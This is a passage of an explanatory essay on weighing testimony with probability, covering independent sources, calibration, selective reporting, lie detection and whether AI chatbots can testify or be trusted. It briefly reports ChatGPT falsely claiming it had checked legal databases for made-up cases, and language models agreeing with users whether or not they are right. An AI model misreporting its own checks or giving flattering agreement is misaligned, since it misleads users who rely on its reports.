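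If four of the five only repeated what the first one said, their agreement adds no evidence, because they would have repeated it whether it was true or false. The likelihood ratio is still 4, and the hearer should stay at 4%. A hearer who treats the five reports as independent will instead be 91% sure.

The hearer could also ask one source the same question five times. A randomiser that answers afresh each time has a 1 in 32 chance of saying yes all five times, so five yeses are some evidence that the source isn't a randomiser. The table compares the three cases for a claim with a starting probability of 1%.

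| Number of yeses | From independent sources | From one source that would guess afresh each time | From copies of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 14% | 7% | 4% |
| 3 | 39% | 12% | 4% |
| 4 | 72% | 20% | 4% |
| 5 | 91% | 33% | 4% |

Independent sources do much better here, but Bovens and Hartmann proved that they don't always. Let r be the chance that an instrument is reliable and a the chance that an unreliable one, which answers at random, gives a yes. Two yeses from one instrument are stronger evidence than one yes from each of two instruments when 2 × (1 − a) × (1 − r) is greater than 1. This happens when the instruments are probably unreliable and an unreliable one seldom gives a yes. In one of their examples, r and a are both 0.2, and the instruments test a consequence of a hypothesis that starts with a probability of 50%. Two yeses raise that probability to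 80% if they come from one instrument and to 77% if they come from two. A second yes from the same instrument makes it much less likely that the instrument is answering at random, and this outweighs the benefit of independence.

The result depends on the assumption that an unreliable source makes a new guess each time it is asked. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, showed that the usual preference for varied evidence holds again if unreliable sources are systematically biased instead. A biased source repeats its error, like a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high. People with a false belief are much more like the scale than like a random guesser, so asking the same person again usually shows what that person believes but adds little evidence about whether the belief is true.

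### Shared teachers and shared mistakes

Most sources are only partly independent of one another. Five doctors may examine a patient separately but have learned from the same textbook. Chatbots from different companies can share errors too, because developers train them on much of the same text.

Suppose five experts attended the same school. There is a two-thirds chance that the school was good, in which case each graduate has a 90% chance of tracking the truth. Otherwise it was bad, and all its graduates are randomisers. Each expert taken alone still has a 60% chance of tracking the truth, so one yes still raises the probability of a claim from 1% to 4%. But five yeses raise it to only 34%, compared with 91% if their training were unconnected, because a bad school would have made all five experts randomisers.

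Even a small suspicion of copying can greatly weaken the evidence from agreement. If there is a 10% chance that four of the sources copied the fifth, and a 90% chance that all five are independent, their agreement raises the claim's probability from 1% to about 16%. With ten sources and the same 10% suspicion, it rises to only 8%. More agreement makes the claim less credible here because unanimity is a sign of copying. Ten independent sources of this quality would all confirm a true claim only 11% of the time, while ten copies always agree.

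Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, tested whether people reason this way. Their 100 participants first estimated how likely the British stock market was to crash within six months (29% on average) and how reliable economists were (64%). They then read predictions from three economists, one after another, all certain that a crash was coming. After the first prediction, participants thought a crash more likely and the economist less reliable, as the model implies. Their trust in him recovered as the others agreed. When a prediction was unsurprising (biologists expecting Norway's salmon population to grow), trust hardly changed.

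Trust fell again when participants learned that all the experts had studied at one school and used the same models. This evidence is less clear because each participant considered one version in which the school had an excellent reputation and another in which it was known for sloppy teaching, and sloppy teaching is a reason to doubt even a single graduate. Madsen and colleagues also tested only the direction of the changes, so their participants may have adjusted far too little for the shared school, or too much.

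### Reading someone else's confidence

Sources often say how sure they are, and calibration is how closely that stated confidence matches the share of their claims that prove true. If an analyst calls many claims 90% certain and only 70% of them prove true, she is overconfident. A listener who knows her record, but nothing else about the subject, can treat her "90%" as 70%.

A badly calibrated source can be more useful than a well-calibrated one. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated and never helps anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Another forecaster says 95% on some days, when it rains 60% of the time, and 40% on the rest, when it rains 10% of the time. His numbers are all wrong, but anyone who has kept a record can correct them, and will then know far more about today's weather. (Adopting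 an expert's probability as one's own takes more than good calibration, for this reason among others.)

The corrected figure of 70% holds only for claims like those in the record. Suppose half of all the claims the analyst considered were true. Among those she called 90% certain, true claims outnumbered false ones by 7 to 3, so her "90%" has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. If she now says "90%" about a claim with a prior of 1%, the hearer should give it a probability of about 2.3%, not 70%. This assumes she is as good at telling true claims from false ones on the new subject as she was on the old one.

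Very high confidence is especially hard to check. A source that calls its claims 99.9% certain should be wrong about once in a thousand claims, so a hundred correct claims in a row don't show that its error rate is that low. If it is actually wrong once in fifty, it makes twenty times as many mistakes as its stated confidence implies. The difference may not matter to someone choosing a restaurant, but it matters a great deal to someone relying on the source to avoid a disastrous mistake.

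Words need the same correction as numbers. Scott Alexander gives a comic example in *Bounded Distrust*, an Astral Codex Ten essay about how to use biased sources. A Soviet government announces a good harvest, and experienced citizens prepare for famine because it did not say "glorious". Less experienced citizens take "good" at face value for five years and lose everything. When the government finally announces a glorious harvest, they assume it is lying again, although this time the news really is good. They have learned that the government is unreliable, but not how to interpret what it says.

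### Misleading people with true sentences

A source that says nothing false can still mislead by choosing which truths to tell. Suppose a trial of a useless drug gives a favourable result 5% of the time by luck, and a trial of a drug that works does so 80% of the time. A doctor gives a new drug a 20% chance of working. If the company runs one trial and reports a favourable result, the likelihood ratio is 80 / 5, or 16, and she should raise her credence that the drug works to 80%.

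Now suppose the company ran 20 trials and tells her only about a favourable one. Even if the drug is useless, the chance that at least one of 20 trials comes out well is 64%. If the drug works, the chance is practically 100%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.6, and she should go from 20% to 28%. If she doesn't know about the other 19 trials, she will go to 80%, even though the company's report is as accurate as before.

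She needs to ask how probable it was that she would hear about such a result if the drug didn't work, but she asks only how probable the result itself was. This depends on how the company chooses what to tell her, so checking its sentences one by one won't protect her. She could ask how many trials it ran, or look for a public register in which companies must list their trials before they know the results.

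Alexander's example is a *Washington Post* article suggesting that Abraham Lincoln was friends with Karl Marx and admired his theories. The article reported that Marx had written to Lincoln, but not that presidents get thousands of letters or that there is no evidence Lincoln read this one. It reported that an American ambassador had told Marx's group that Lincoln appreciated their support, but not that the reply was a form letter. It also said Lincoln was almost certainly a regular reader of Marx, because he read a newspaper in which Marx published. Alexander thinks the article mostly kept to literal truth but would still leave an ordinary reader with a false belief.

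### Trusting a biased source on some things

Alexander argues that even after an article like that, a reader shouldn't stop believing the newspaper altogether. He is a liberal who distrusts Fox News, but if it showed live footage of a mass shooting at Yankee Stadium, he would believe the shooting had happened. If it then showed police naming a suspect at a press conference, he would believe that too, even if the suspect's background suited the channel's politics, because Fox slants its coverage but doesn't hire actors and invent massacres. He thinks a conservative who was right to dismiss the Lincoln article can likewise believe the *Washington Post* when it reports that nobody rigged the 2020 election.

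One source can have very different likelihood ratios for different kinds of claim. Suppose a channel reports a shooting in a stadium 99% of the time when there is one and once in 100,000 times when there isn't, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 99,000. Suppose the same channel calls the other party's policy a failure 95% of the time when the policy has failed and 90% of the time when it hasn't, so the likelihood ratio is barely above 1. Viewers who used a single score for the channel's trustworthiness would doubt the shooting or believe the verdict on the policy.

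The two kinds of claim differ mostly in the consequences of being caught misleading people. Thousands of people can see whether there was a shooting in a stadium, and inventing one would cause a scandal, whereas a few critics complained about the Lincoln article and nobody else cared. Many institutions with different interests examined the 2020 election. A motive to mislead is therefore not enough to discredit a report. It also matters whether the source could get away with a false claim.

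Alexander extends the argument to academic experts. He believes that they sometimes obstruct research whose results they dislike, but seldom put their names to a clear, specific statement they know to be false. He therefore gives real weight to climatologists' flat, public agreement that humans are warming the planet. By the same reasoning, a vague or evasive statement should make a hearer wonder why the experts didn't say something plainer. This reasoning helps only against deliberate falsehood, because fear of scandal doesn't stop a whole profession from being sincerely wrong.

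Knowing where a source draws the line is a skill, and Alexander admits that it is a hard one, that he could be wrong about how good he is at it, and that people without it may be safer distrusting everything than believing everything. He and Alexandros Marinos agreed that a mechanical reading of the studies favoured ivermectin as a treatment for COVID, that the experts best placed to judge the studies thought the drug didn't work, and that experts are sometimes biased. Alexander still sided with the experts, and Marinos did not.

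Disagreements like this can persist even if nobody reasons badly. In *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, Henderson and Gebharter use a Bayesian model to show that people can move apart on the same evidence because they start with different opinions of the sources. Suppose two readers both give a claim 50%, and one newspaper affirms it while another denies it. The first reader gives the affirming newspaper a 60% chance of tracking the truth and the denying newspaper 20%. The second reader reverses these figures. After reading both newspapers, the first reader gives the claim 73% and the second gives it 27%. Showing them more articles from the same two newspapers may not help. The readers would do better to compare the newspapers' records on questions whose answers they both accept.

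### When to act on a report

How sure someone has to be before acting depends on what she stands to gain and lose. Suppose a dealer offers a collector a painting. If it is genuine, she will make £1,000 by buying it, and if it is a fake, she will lose £9,000. With a credence of p that it is genuine, she should buy only if

p × 1,000 > (1 − p) × 9,000

which is true when p is above 90%. In general, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, where both are measured against what would happen if she did nothing.

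She starts out 50% confident that the painting is genuine. An expert of the kind Bovens and Hartmann describe tells her it is, which raises her confidence to 80%. If believing something only requires thinking it more likely than not, which is what Millican means by establishing it, she now believes the painting is genuine. She still shouldn't buy it, because at 80% she would lose £1,000 on average. She accepts what the expert told her, though he might feel insulted, and is only declining to risk £9 for every £1 she could win.

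She could ask a second, independent expert. If he also says yes, her confidence will rise to 94% and she should buy. If he says no, it will fall back to 50% and she should not buy. There is a 68% chance that he will say yes, and asking him is worth £280 to her on average, so she should pay any fee below that. His opinion is worth nothing to her if he would only repeat what the first expert told him.

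The threshold for acting on a report can be far below 50% when acting on a false one would do little harm and the possible gain is large. Suppose a stranger tells a man that there is a gas leak in his building, and this raises the man's estimate of the chance of a leak from 1% to 4%. If leaving would take him ten minutes and staying could kill him, he should go outside and call the gas company, even though he thinks there is probably no leak and the stranger probably doesn't know what he is talking about.

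## What supports default trust in people, and do AI systems share it?

The man who leaves his building because a stranger mentioned gas knows nothing about the stranger's record. Hearers are often in that position, but they still have reasons to trust the speaker. Most people who tell a stranger something believe it, would be worse off if caught saying something false, make familiar kinds of mistakes, and have made some effort to speak. Each of these makes a person more likely to assert a claim when it is true than when it is false, so even an unknown speaker's word has a likelihood ratio above 1. A chatbot's answer can look exactly like a person's even when none of these conditions holds.

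### How readily people believe each other

Timothy Levine, who studies communication, argues in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that people believe others unless something triggers suspicion, and that until then they don't even think of doubting. He got the idea as a graduate student from an experiment that he and Steve McCornack published in 1990, in which even participants who had been made highly suspicious leaned towards believing what they heard. At first he put this down to lazy thinking. He now considers the habit useful, because communication could not function without it and most people are mostly honest most of the time.

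People are bad at spotting lies by watching and listening. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled research in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. Usually half the statements were lies, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The judges were right 54% of the time. They believed 61% of the truths and 53% of the lies, or 57% of all statements when half were true. Truths were therefore only about 1.15 times as likely to be believed as lies (a likelihood ratio of 61 / 53). American courts nonetheless instruct jurors to consider a witness's demeanour.

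Lies are rarer in everyday life than in these experiments. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data, taking into account the artificial even split between lies and truths. Suppose 95 of every 100 statements a woman hears are honest. If she believes them all, she is right 95 times. If she sorts them with the average judge's skill, she is right about 60 times, because she catches two of the five lies but rejects 37 honest statements. So where lies are rare, default trust works much better than sorting, provided that no single lie would ruin her.

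Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic vigilance*, argue that people have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. Without them, depending on others might not benefit us. Some of this vigilance appears early, so small children are a little less credulous than Reid described. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, found that children as young as three preferred the word of a kind informant to that of a malicious one. At four they began to understand that what a liar tells them is false.

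The 54% figure doesn't refute this. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the speaker and the judge already knew each other, so the judges couldn't draw on a speaker's record or ask other people about them. Levine also thinks that people's manner is a poor guide to whether they are lying, and that better methods exist. Both accounts allow a hearer to believe by default until she has reason not to. They differ over how much checking she does before then, which experiments on strangers can't settle.

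The cues that make people doubt one another will probably be missing when a chatbot is wrong. Bond and DePaulo describe a worldwide stereotype of the liar as someone who fidgets, avoids eye contact and struggles to speak, and they expect people to believe whoever resembles it least. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) reports that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence. A chatbot doesn't fidget, and its prose seldom reads as incompetent. *Caveat Usor*, a short philosophical paper, recommends that users who have stopped questioning an AI system be ready to start again if they see signs of malfunction. This is sensible advice, but it only helps with errors that produce such signs.

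### Something to lose

People can be punished for saying false things. A witness can go to prison for perjury, and a doctor can lose her licence. Informal penalties also matter. In a study that Bond and DePaulo cite, college students rated 555 personality traits and put being a liar at the bottom. A speaker who expects to meet his listeners again has a reason to check what he tells them.

Talk can be informative even if lying carries no penalty, as long as the speaker and the hearer want roughly the same thing. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed this in 1982 with a mathematical model of "cheap talk". Suppose a builder inspects a roof and learns how much the owner should spend, which is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to £1,000. He wants her to spend £100 more than that. She can't trust an exact figure from him, because he would add £100 to it, and if she subtracted £100,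 he would add £200.

She can believe a vaguer claim. Suppose he says "small job" when the right sum is below £300 and "big job" when it is above, and she spends £150 or £650, the middle of each range. If the right sum is £200, he would like her to spend £300. He does best by telling the truth, because £150 is closer to £300 than £650 is. The same holds for every other sum, so his two phrases are credible even though nobody will punish him for lying. With these figures, three phrases wouldn't be credible. If he wanted her to overspend by £250 or more, she could learn nothing from what he said.

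A chatbot can't lose a licence or a job for making a false claim. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers $5,000 for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had made up. Magnus recounts that one of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and got the reply that it had double-checked in legal databases, which it had no means of consulting. The same reply from a junior colleague would have been some evidence that the cases were real, because a colleague who invented such a check would be risking his job.

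However, the company that made the chatbot can lose customers, which gives it a reason to reduce errors. Its reputation depends on millions of answers taken together, so one bad answer about one roof will hardly affect it. The company is also under the most pressure to fix mistakes that people notice. Magnus points out that when a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have publicly ridiculed, its engineers may have improved it in general or may have patched only that answer. Human reputations have the same weakness, since people don't lose face over errors that go unnoticed. But a person, unlike a company, usually has something at stake in a particular claim to a particular hearer.

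The company's interests also overlap only partly with the user's. It wants her to get correct answers and to come back, and a developer can end up training a system to please users. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, she is getting advice from a sender without knowing how far its interests differ from hers.

### A belief behind the words

When a student tells Magnus that she comes from Vermont, he assumes that she knows where she comes from and is being sincere. Her statement is evidence of her belief, and her belief is evidence of the fact, because people generally form such beliefs by seeing, remembering and asking. There is some dispute about how strongly a statement indicates the speaker's belief. *The truth comes naturally! Does it?* (2014) finds support in cognitive psychology for the view that speakers tell the truth by default, but a rival theory holds that lying may come just as naturally.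 If the rival theory is right, hearers rely more than they suppose on reputations and sanctions to keep speakers honest.

Sincere speakers also signal when they are guessing. Magnus says that even his roughest drafts distinguish what he is reporting from what he is speculating about, and that a chatbot's output does not. In his view, a chatbot's hedged or confident wording is set independently of the claims it accompanies. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe a language model's output as a random walk through a network of words. They argue that the same process produces both true and false sentences, so a fabricated answer is not a malfunction.

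Some evidence suggests that these systems model more than words. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model only on records of Othello games and found that it formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that a chatbot learns from all kinds of text, so its representation of the board has to compete with debates about the game's history and analyses of Shakespeare's play.

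If Magnus and Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that there is no belief behind a language model's words, a user can't reason "it says so, and it has no motive to lie, so it's probably true". The answers could still be reliable, as a thermometer's readings are. Sentences can match the facts because sincere people wrote the training text, or because a program looked the answer up. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that attaching aids such as lookup programs to a language model makes it "more convincing rather than more knowing". Counting the model's correct answers with and without these aids would show whether they also make it right more often.

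### Predictable mistakes

People can guess how others will go wrong because they make the same kinds of mistakes themselves. A witness who saw a car at dusk is probably right that it was a car but could easily be mistaken about its colour. A guest who says there were fifty people at a party might be off by twenty but not by a thousand.

In the comments on *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Matthew Braham describes comparing his own marking of 49 exam scripts with that of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. He concluded that Claude had done better. He had grown tired, been lenient towards elegant handwriting and marked too harshly for stretches at a time. Anyone who has marked exams could have predicted these lapses and advised him to take a break.

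Shared psychology also makes spot checks work. A reader who knows part of a subject can test a source on that part and trust it on the rest, since, as Magnus says, it would be a coincidence if the source's knowledge ended exactly where hers did. Suppose half of the people who talk about medieval France know the subject and are right 95% of the time, while the other half are right 50% of the time. A stranger's first answer then has a 72.5% chance of being right. If he answers five test questions correctly, the chance that he knows the subject rises to 96%, and the chance that his next answer is right rises to 93%.

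This calculation assumes that a source that is right about one topic is more likely to be right about related ones. Magnus found in 2023 that ChatGPT could explain the argument from inductive risk quite well, but often gave terrible answers about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a closely related idea that few papers discuss. It once listed the thesis's namesakes as William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. If a system's accuracy on one topic doesn't predict its accuracy on the next, five correct answers leave the reader's confidence at 72.5%.

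Chatbots have improved greatly since then, but their mistakes can still surprise people. Another commenter on Daily Nous gave Claude a 700-page epic poem and asked where a certain couplet appeared. Claude made up line numbers, and the commenter found it disturbing that it failed at something so basic. Kenny Easwaran replied that language models are particularly bad at finding the exact location of a text, which any word processor can do. He thought Claude would do better if asked for metaphors about birds, and he called it a rookie mistake to infer from one failure that a system must be worse at everything that seems harder to people. Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue this more broadly in a draft paper, where they call AI a "strange intelligence".

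A user can learn these oddities by practice, as Easwaran recommends, though she needed no practice with the guest at the party. This knowledge substitutes for shared psychology, but she has to acquire it separately for each system and may have to revise it when the developer releases a new version.

### The trouble someone took

Someone who spends three months writing up an argument has judged it worth the time. Suppose that a fifth of philosophers' ideas deserve a paper, and that philosophers finish papers on half of these good ideas but only one in twenty of the bad ones, because they find flaws while writing or get discouraged. The existence of a finished paper then has a likelihood ratio of 10, so even before anyone reads it, the chance that the idea is good rises from 20% to 71%. Now suppose that software can turn any idea into a paper in an afternoon, and philosophers finish papers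 on 90% of the good ideas and 60% of the bad ones. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.5, and a finished paper raises the chance only from 20% to 27%.

In *Ravens and robots* (John Q, 2026), the economist John Quiggin describes how easy it has become to produce a paper that looks like standard academic work. He took a thought about an old puzzle in the theory of evidence and argued it through with OpenAI's Deep Research until he had a working paper. It may be good, since he knows the neighbouring field well and had to refine his position along the way, but a reader can't tell that from how polished it looks.

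Good prose used to be a rough sign of care. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) reports research led by Mathijs De Vaan of the University of California, Berkeley. He says that in papers people wrote themselves, poor writing went with poorer research. When authors used language models, the relationship reversed, and polished, complex writing often accompanied work that was not accepted for publication. In Marketplace's *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026), Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says AI puts "a kind of sheen" on articles whose underlying argument "isn't quite there".

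Some readers want people to put in the effort of writing for themselves. In *I want your own words*, the software developer seanmonstar (2026) asks people to write their own bug reports, because he can't tell whether they understand a generated one well enough to answer his questions. He says he is torn, because the bug may be real and he wants to fix it. The investor Paul Graham objects more strongly, in a remark quoted by Willison (2026), that an email signed by a person but written by AI "feels like being lied to".

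Effort shows that a writer thought something was worth saying. It is good evidence of quality only if the writer also has good judgement, since cranks put a lot of effort into their writing too.

### Does it matter who wrote an argument?

In July 2026, Schwitzgebel drew on these considerations to explain why he doesn't want to receive AI-written emails about philosophy and why he thinks philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions. Daily Nous quotes his reasoning at length. He argues that a text gives evidence for a view, but readers also need evidence about how good that evidence is, and expert authorship provides some. He thinks expert authorship would count even if an AI system had produced exactly the same words. He grants that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but readers have limited time and expertise, and must decide what to read, how far to trust the details,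 and how far to let an author's phrasing shape their own thinking.

He gives two reasons for preferring the human expert. The first is that "human experts think differently and better than LLMs", down to choices of wording that they couldn't explain. This reason depends on relative reliability, so if a system's work on some subject became better than the experts', readers would have the same reason to prefer the system's text. His second reason, which would apply even in that case, is that an author who reads over a generated draft and approves it lets approximate words pass that she would never have chosen herself. Her signature shows only that she didn't object, which is weaker evidence than her having composed the text.

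Dale Miller objected that if a paper has appeared in *Ethics*, a leading journal, he has such strong evidence that it is worth reading that it matters little whether a human wrote it. Publication would screen off the author, in the sense of Yudkowsky's sprinkler example. A commenter calling himself Grumpy Logician answered that publication is far from enough to do this, since published papers vary dramatically even in top journals and the author has usually thought about the topic far more than any reviewer. Miller conceded that authorship matters when he respects the author's work, but he wasn't sure how strongly he should prefer a paper by an unknown human to one by an AI system in the same journal.

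Miller seems right about the unknown author as long as the reviewing is careful, which is becoming harder to assume. *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?* describes rampant use of AI by reviewers for ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference that required disclosure of such use. Publication also comes too late to help an editor decide which papers deserve a reviewer's time.

Others replied that only the quality of the argument should count. In *Is it irresponsible for academics to refuse to use AI?*, Bloom quotes the philosopher Ángel Pinillos, who imagines a medical journal rejecting the cure for a deadly disease because AI produced the paper. Everyone would call that a grave error. Bloom proposes that experts compare papers blind, and says that an author who could write a better paper with AI's help would be irresponsible not to use it. In *Strokovna revija*, an article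 in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, a co-editor of the *Journal of Controversial Ideas* asks why a journal should reject a paper that the best human and AI reviewers agree is good enough.

All of this is true of a paper that somebody competent has already assessed, but Schwitzgebel is talking about the stage before that. When Braham asked whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, would be worth reading if it came from an AI, Kris Rhodes answered that the relevant question is whether to read a paper in which a computer *claims* to have proved it. Easwaran had spoken to someone at OpenAI who had generated about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen appeared to contain correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about, and he thought roughly 10 were worth reading. This account is second-hand and concerns one person's papers. Those ten are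 still a remarkable achievement, but a reader who opened the thousand at random would need to try about a hundred to find one.

Mathematicians can often check a claim much faster than they could have found it. Braham reports that Levent Alpöge used an Anthropic model to find a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, and that others began checking it at once. Patrick Lin doubts that philosophers can do the same, because philosophical questions seldom have answers that a reader can verify. Clues about which claims to assess are more useful in fields where assessment is slow.

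Authorship matters again when a text is hard to follow. A commenter called Meme noticed that he had always assumed a human author's difficult reasoning would make sense if he kept at it, but he had no such confidence in a difficult passage by Claude. This is a form of default trust that few people look for, since he trusted human authors to mean something before judging whether they were right.

Schwitzgebel's proposal is hard to apply because readers often can't tell who wrote a text. Braham circulated a quiz on telling human hotel reviews from generated ones, and his colleagues scored between 53% and 66%, not far from Bond and DePaulo's lie-catchers. One commenter scored 75% and argued that longer texts would be easier. Asking authors doesn't work well either. Bradford reports in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* that Yi Bu and Yongyuan He examined more than a million scientific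 papers, and most of those with signs of AI use did not disclose it, whatever the journal's policy. Eli Alshanetsky agrees with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's words but fears that a rule requiring them would depend on pledges and editors' hunches, and would favour authors whom editors already trust.

### What a thousand test questions can do

AI systems have compared poorly with people so far, but they can be tested more thoroughly than any human speaker. Anyone can put thousands of questions to a system and count the right answers. If it gets 95% of 2,000 randomly chosen questions right, its true accuracy on questions of that kind is very probably within one percentage point of 95%. A human adviser might have made only 20 checkable claims. If 19 were right, he also scored 95%, but his true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to nearly 100%. The system's test results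 are also useful to everyone who uses the same version for the same kind of question, whereas the adviser's record helps only his own clients.

An AI system also has no career to protect. Bond and DePaulo note that people lie to avoid embarrassment and to make a good impression, and an expert who has defended a theory for thirty years has reasons unrelated to the evidence to keep defending it. But a system with no position to defend may also give one up too easily. John Q found that Deep Research argued vigorously for the mainstream view of his puzzle but eventually agreed with him, which he says is usual with language models. If a system would have agreed whether he was right or wrong, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.

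Testing has limits as well. Test questions have known answers, while users tend to ask about things they don't know. Developers choose which results to publish, as the drug company with 20 trials did. Magnus found that accuracy can also depend on what came earlier in the conversation. Testers can meet some of these objections by sampling the questions people actually ask and paying experts to check the answers. This is expensive, but nobody could test a passer-by who gives directions to a hotel this way.

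If an AI system has a good measured record on some kind of question, a follower of Hume can trust its answers to such questions by default, without checking each one. But users still have no grounds for trusting AI systems in general, the way a traveller may trust passers-by. The traveller can believe a person nobody has tested, because that person has neighbours, beliefs and a human memory like everyone else. A new chatbot resembles older ones in its design and training text, so their records are some evidence about the new one, but a change in training could have altered its accuracy on the very questions a user cares about.

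She therefore does better to limit her default trust to subjects on which the system is reliable. Suppose she asks it 1,000 questions, of which 900 are about geography, where it is right 98% of the time, and 100 ask for references to legal cases, where it is right 70% of the time. Its overall accuracy is about 95%. Believing every answer would give her 48 false beliefs, while believing the geography answers and looking up the 100 cases would give her 18.

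## Can an AI system be trusted, or only relied on?

A woman who believes a chatbot's geography answers because it did well on a test relies on it much as she relies on her thermometer. When her brother tells her what the capital of Mongolia is, he seems to give her something more, because she has his word and can blame him if he is wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether his word gives her a further reason to believe him or only the right to blame him. If it does give her a further reason, people lack that reason when they learn from machines.

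### What a speaker adds by telling you

In 2005 the philosopher Richard Moran gave the best-known statement of the assurance view. On this view, a speaker who tells someone that a train leaves at six reveals what she thinks and also takes responsibility for its being true. Her taking responsibility is itself a reason for the hearer to believe her. Moran thought that people who treat testimony as ordinary evidence overlook a difference between the two. If a detective discovers that somebody left a cigarette end at a crime scene to influence him, it loses most of its value as evidence. Speakers also choose their words to influence what people believe, yet hearers don't count this against them. Moran's explanation is that a speaker, unlike someone who plants a clue, becomes answerable for what she openly tells you.

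In the same year, Edward Hinchman described telling as an invitation to trust. If the speaker is trustworthy, a hearer who accepts the invitation is entitled to believe him without first checking his record. A hearer who believes him only after checking his record has declined the invitation, which helps explain why friends find such checking insulting.

The example of the cigarette end is a weaker argument than it looks. Planted clues are bad evidence because people who plant them usually want to mislead. But a walker who marks a path with arrows also leaves signs on purpose, and her arrows are a better guide than the footprints of someone who may have been lost. Most speakers mean to inform, so their words are more like the arrows than like planted clues.

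Jennifer Lackey, who invented the story of the aliens' notebook, raised a different objection. In her example, a man listening through a wall hears one colleague tell another something about their boss. Nobody has assured him of anything or invited his trust, but if the speaker is reliable, he has as good a reason to believe the claim as the colleague who was told. A defender of Moran can answer that only that colleague has a right to complain if the claim is false, but this difference in what the speaker owes each of them doesn't make the claim more likely to be true.

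In *Learning from Words* (2008), Lackey went further and argued that hearers learn from what speakers say, whatever the speakers believe. Her best-known case is a creationist schoolteacher who thinks she has a duty to teach what the scientific evidence supports. She tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Her pupils learn this from her although she doesn't believe it, because what she says in class is reliable.

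Critics can reply that the pupils learn it from biologists who do believe it, and that the teacher only passes it on. The same could be true of a chatbot's answers on well-known subjects, since much of its training text comes from people who believed what they wrote. But this reply doesn't apply when a mathematician uses a model to find a counterexample to an old conjecture, because nobody already believed the result.

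Lackey didn't extend her view to machines, though it seems to have room for them. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, points out that her definition of testimony is met if either the speaker reasonably intends to convey some information or someone reasonably takes the speaker's act to convey it. A chatbot's answer seems to meet the second condition. But Lackey also holds that people get testimonial beliefs only from persons, who have intentions, desires and motives.

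### The case against machine testimony

Elizabeth Fricker, who argues that hearers should be watchful, calls recorded train announcements "fake testimony" because they sound like a person making statements but are not. In a 2023 talk, *Real and Fake Testimony*, she applied the term to Siri, ChatGPT and the "polite young man" who gives directions from her phone. These systems do what their makers intended by mimicking an act of communication. She then asked whether the difference between real and fake testimony also changes how such words can spread information.

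According to Freiman, Fricker wrote in 2015 that a passenger who finds out that a station announcement comes from a machine keeps her basis for believing it. That seems right, but the basis is partly that the railway wants its passengers to catch their trains and has put the correct times into the system. Nobody chose the sentence that a chatbot produces about a rare disease, so a user who finds out that a chatbot wrote it needs another basis for believing it, such as the chatbot's record of answers on that subject.

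Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that AI systems aren't the kind of thing that can be trusted. He was objecting to a European Commission expert group's call for "trustworthy AI". On some accounts, trusting someone means counting on their good will, and on others it means holding them to an obligation. Ryan thinks AI systems can't be trusted in either sense because they have no feelings and nobody can hold them responsible. A third account requires only good grounds to expect a certain performance. AI systems can meet that requirement, but Ryan calls this reliance rather than trust. He also worried that talk of trustworthy machines would distract from the people who build and use them.

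Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, draw the stronger conclusion that a machine's outputs are "evidentially worthless" unless a person vouches for them. They start from Robert Brandom's theory that to assert something is to commit to defending it with reasons and acting accordingly. On this theory, a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to save his favourite toy, hasn't grasped what he is saying. They argue that a machine can't take on commitments, because nobody can hold it responsible for anything, and so it can't assert anything. On their view, its outputs in themselves therefore give nobody a reason to believe or do anything.

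Brandom illustrates the difference with a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" at red things. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as she could from a photocell. But a person who calls something red is also committed to its being coloured and not green, and others can use what he says as a premise in their own reasoning. Sparrow and Flenady think AI systems are like the parrot. They concede that ChatGPT can often produce the sentence that a red thing isn't green, but object that it can't stop at a red light or take the blame for failing to. A driverless car does stop at red lights, so the objection depends mainly on whether an AI system can take the blame.

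Sparrow and Flenady argue that people can't blame a machine because blame makes sense only where remorse and punishment do, and we recognise remorse in faces, voices and bodies. Nobody could tell whether something that looks like a filing cabinet felt remorse or only pretended to. They admit that this argument is controversial, and say that readers can replace it with any other reason for denying that machines are responsible.

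*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025) discusses people who post text from large language models (LLMs) online as if they had written it. TsviBT wants anyone who asserts something in public to stake some reputation on it, so that others can track how often that person is right, and on what. He also wants to ask follow-up questions and trace claims to their source. Suppose David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got their stories from Eve, David has only one witness, and he can find this out only if people say where their claims come from. Text from an LLM blurs its sources together. TsviBT adds that even if LLMs turned out to have minds, the text still wouldn't be the testimony of the person who posted it.

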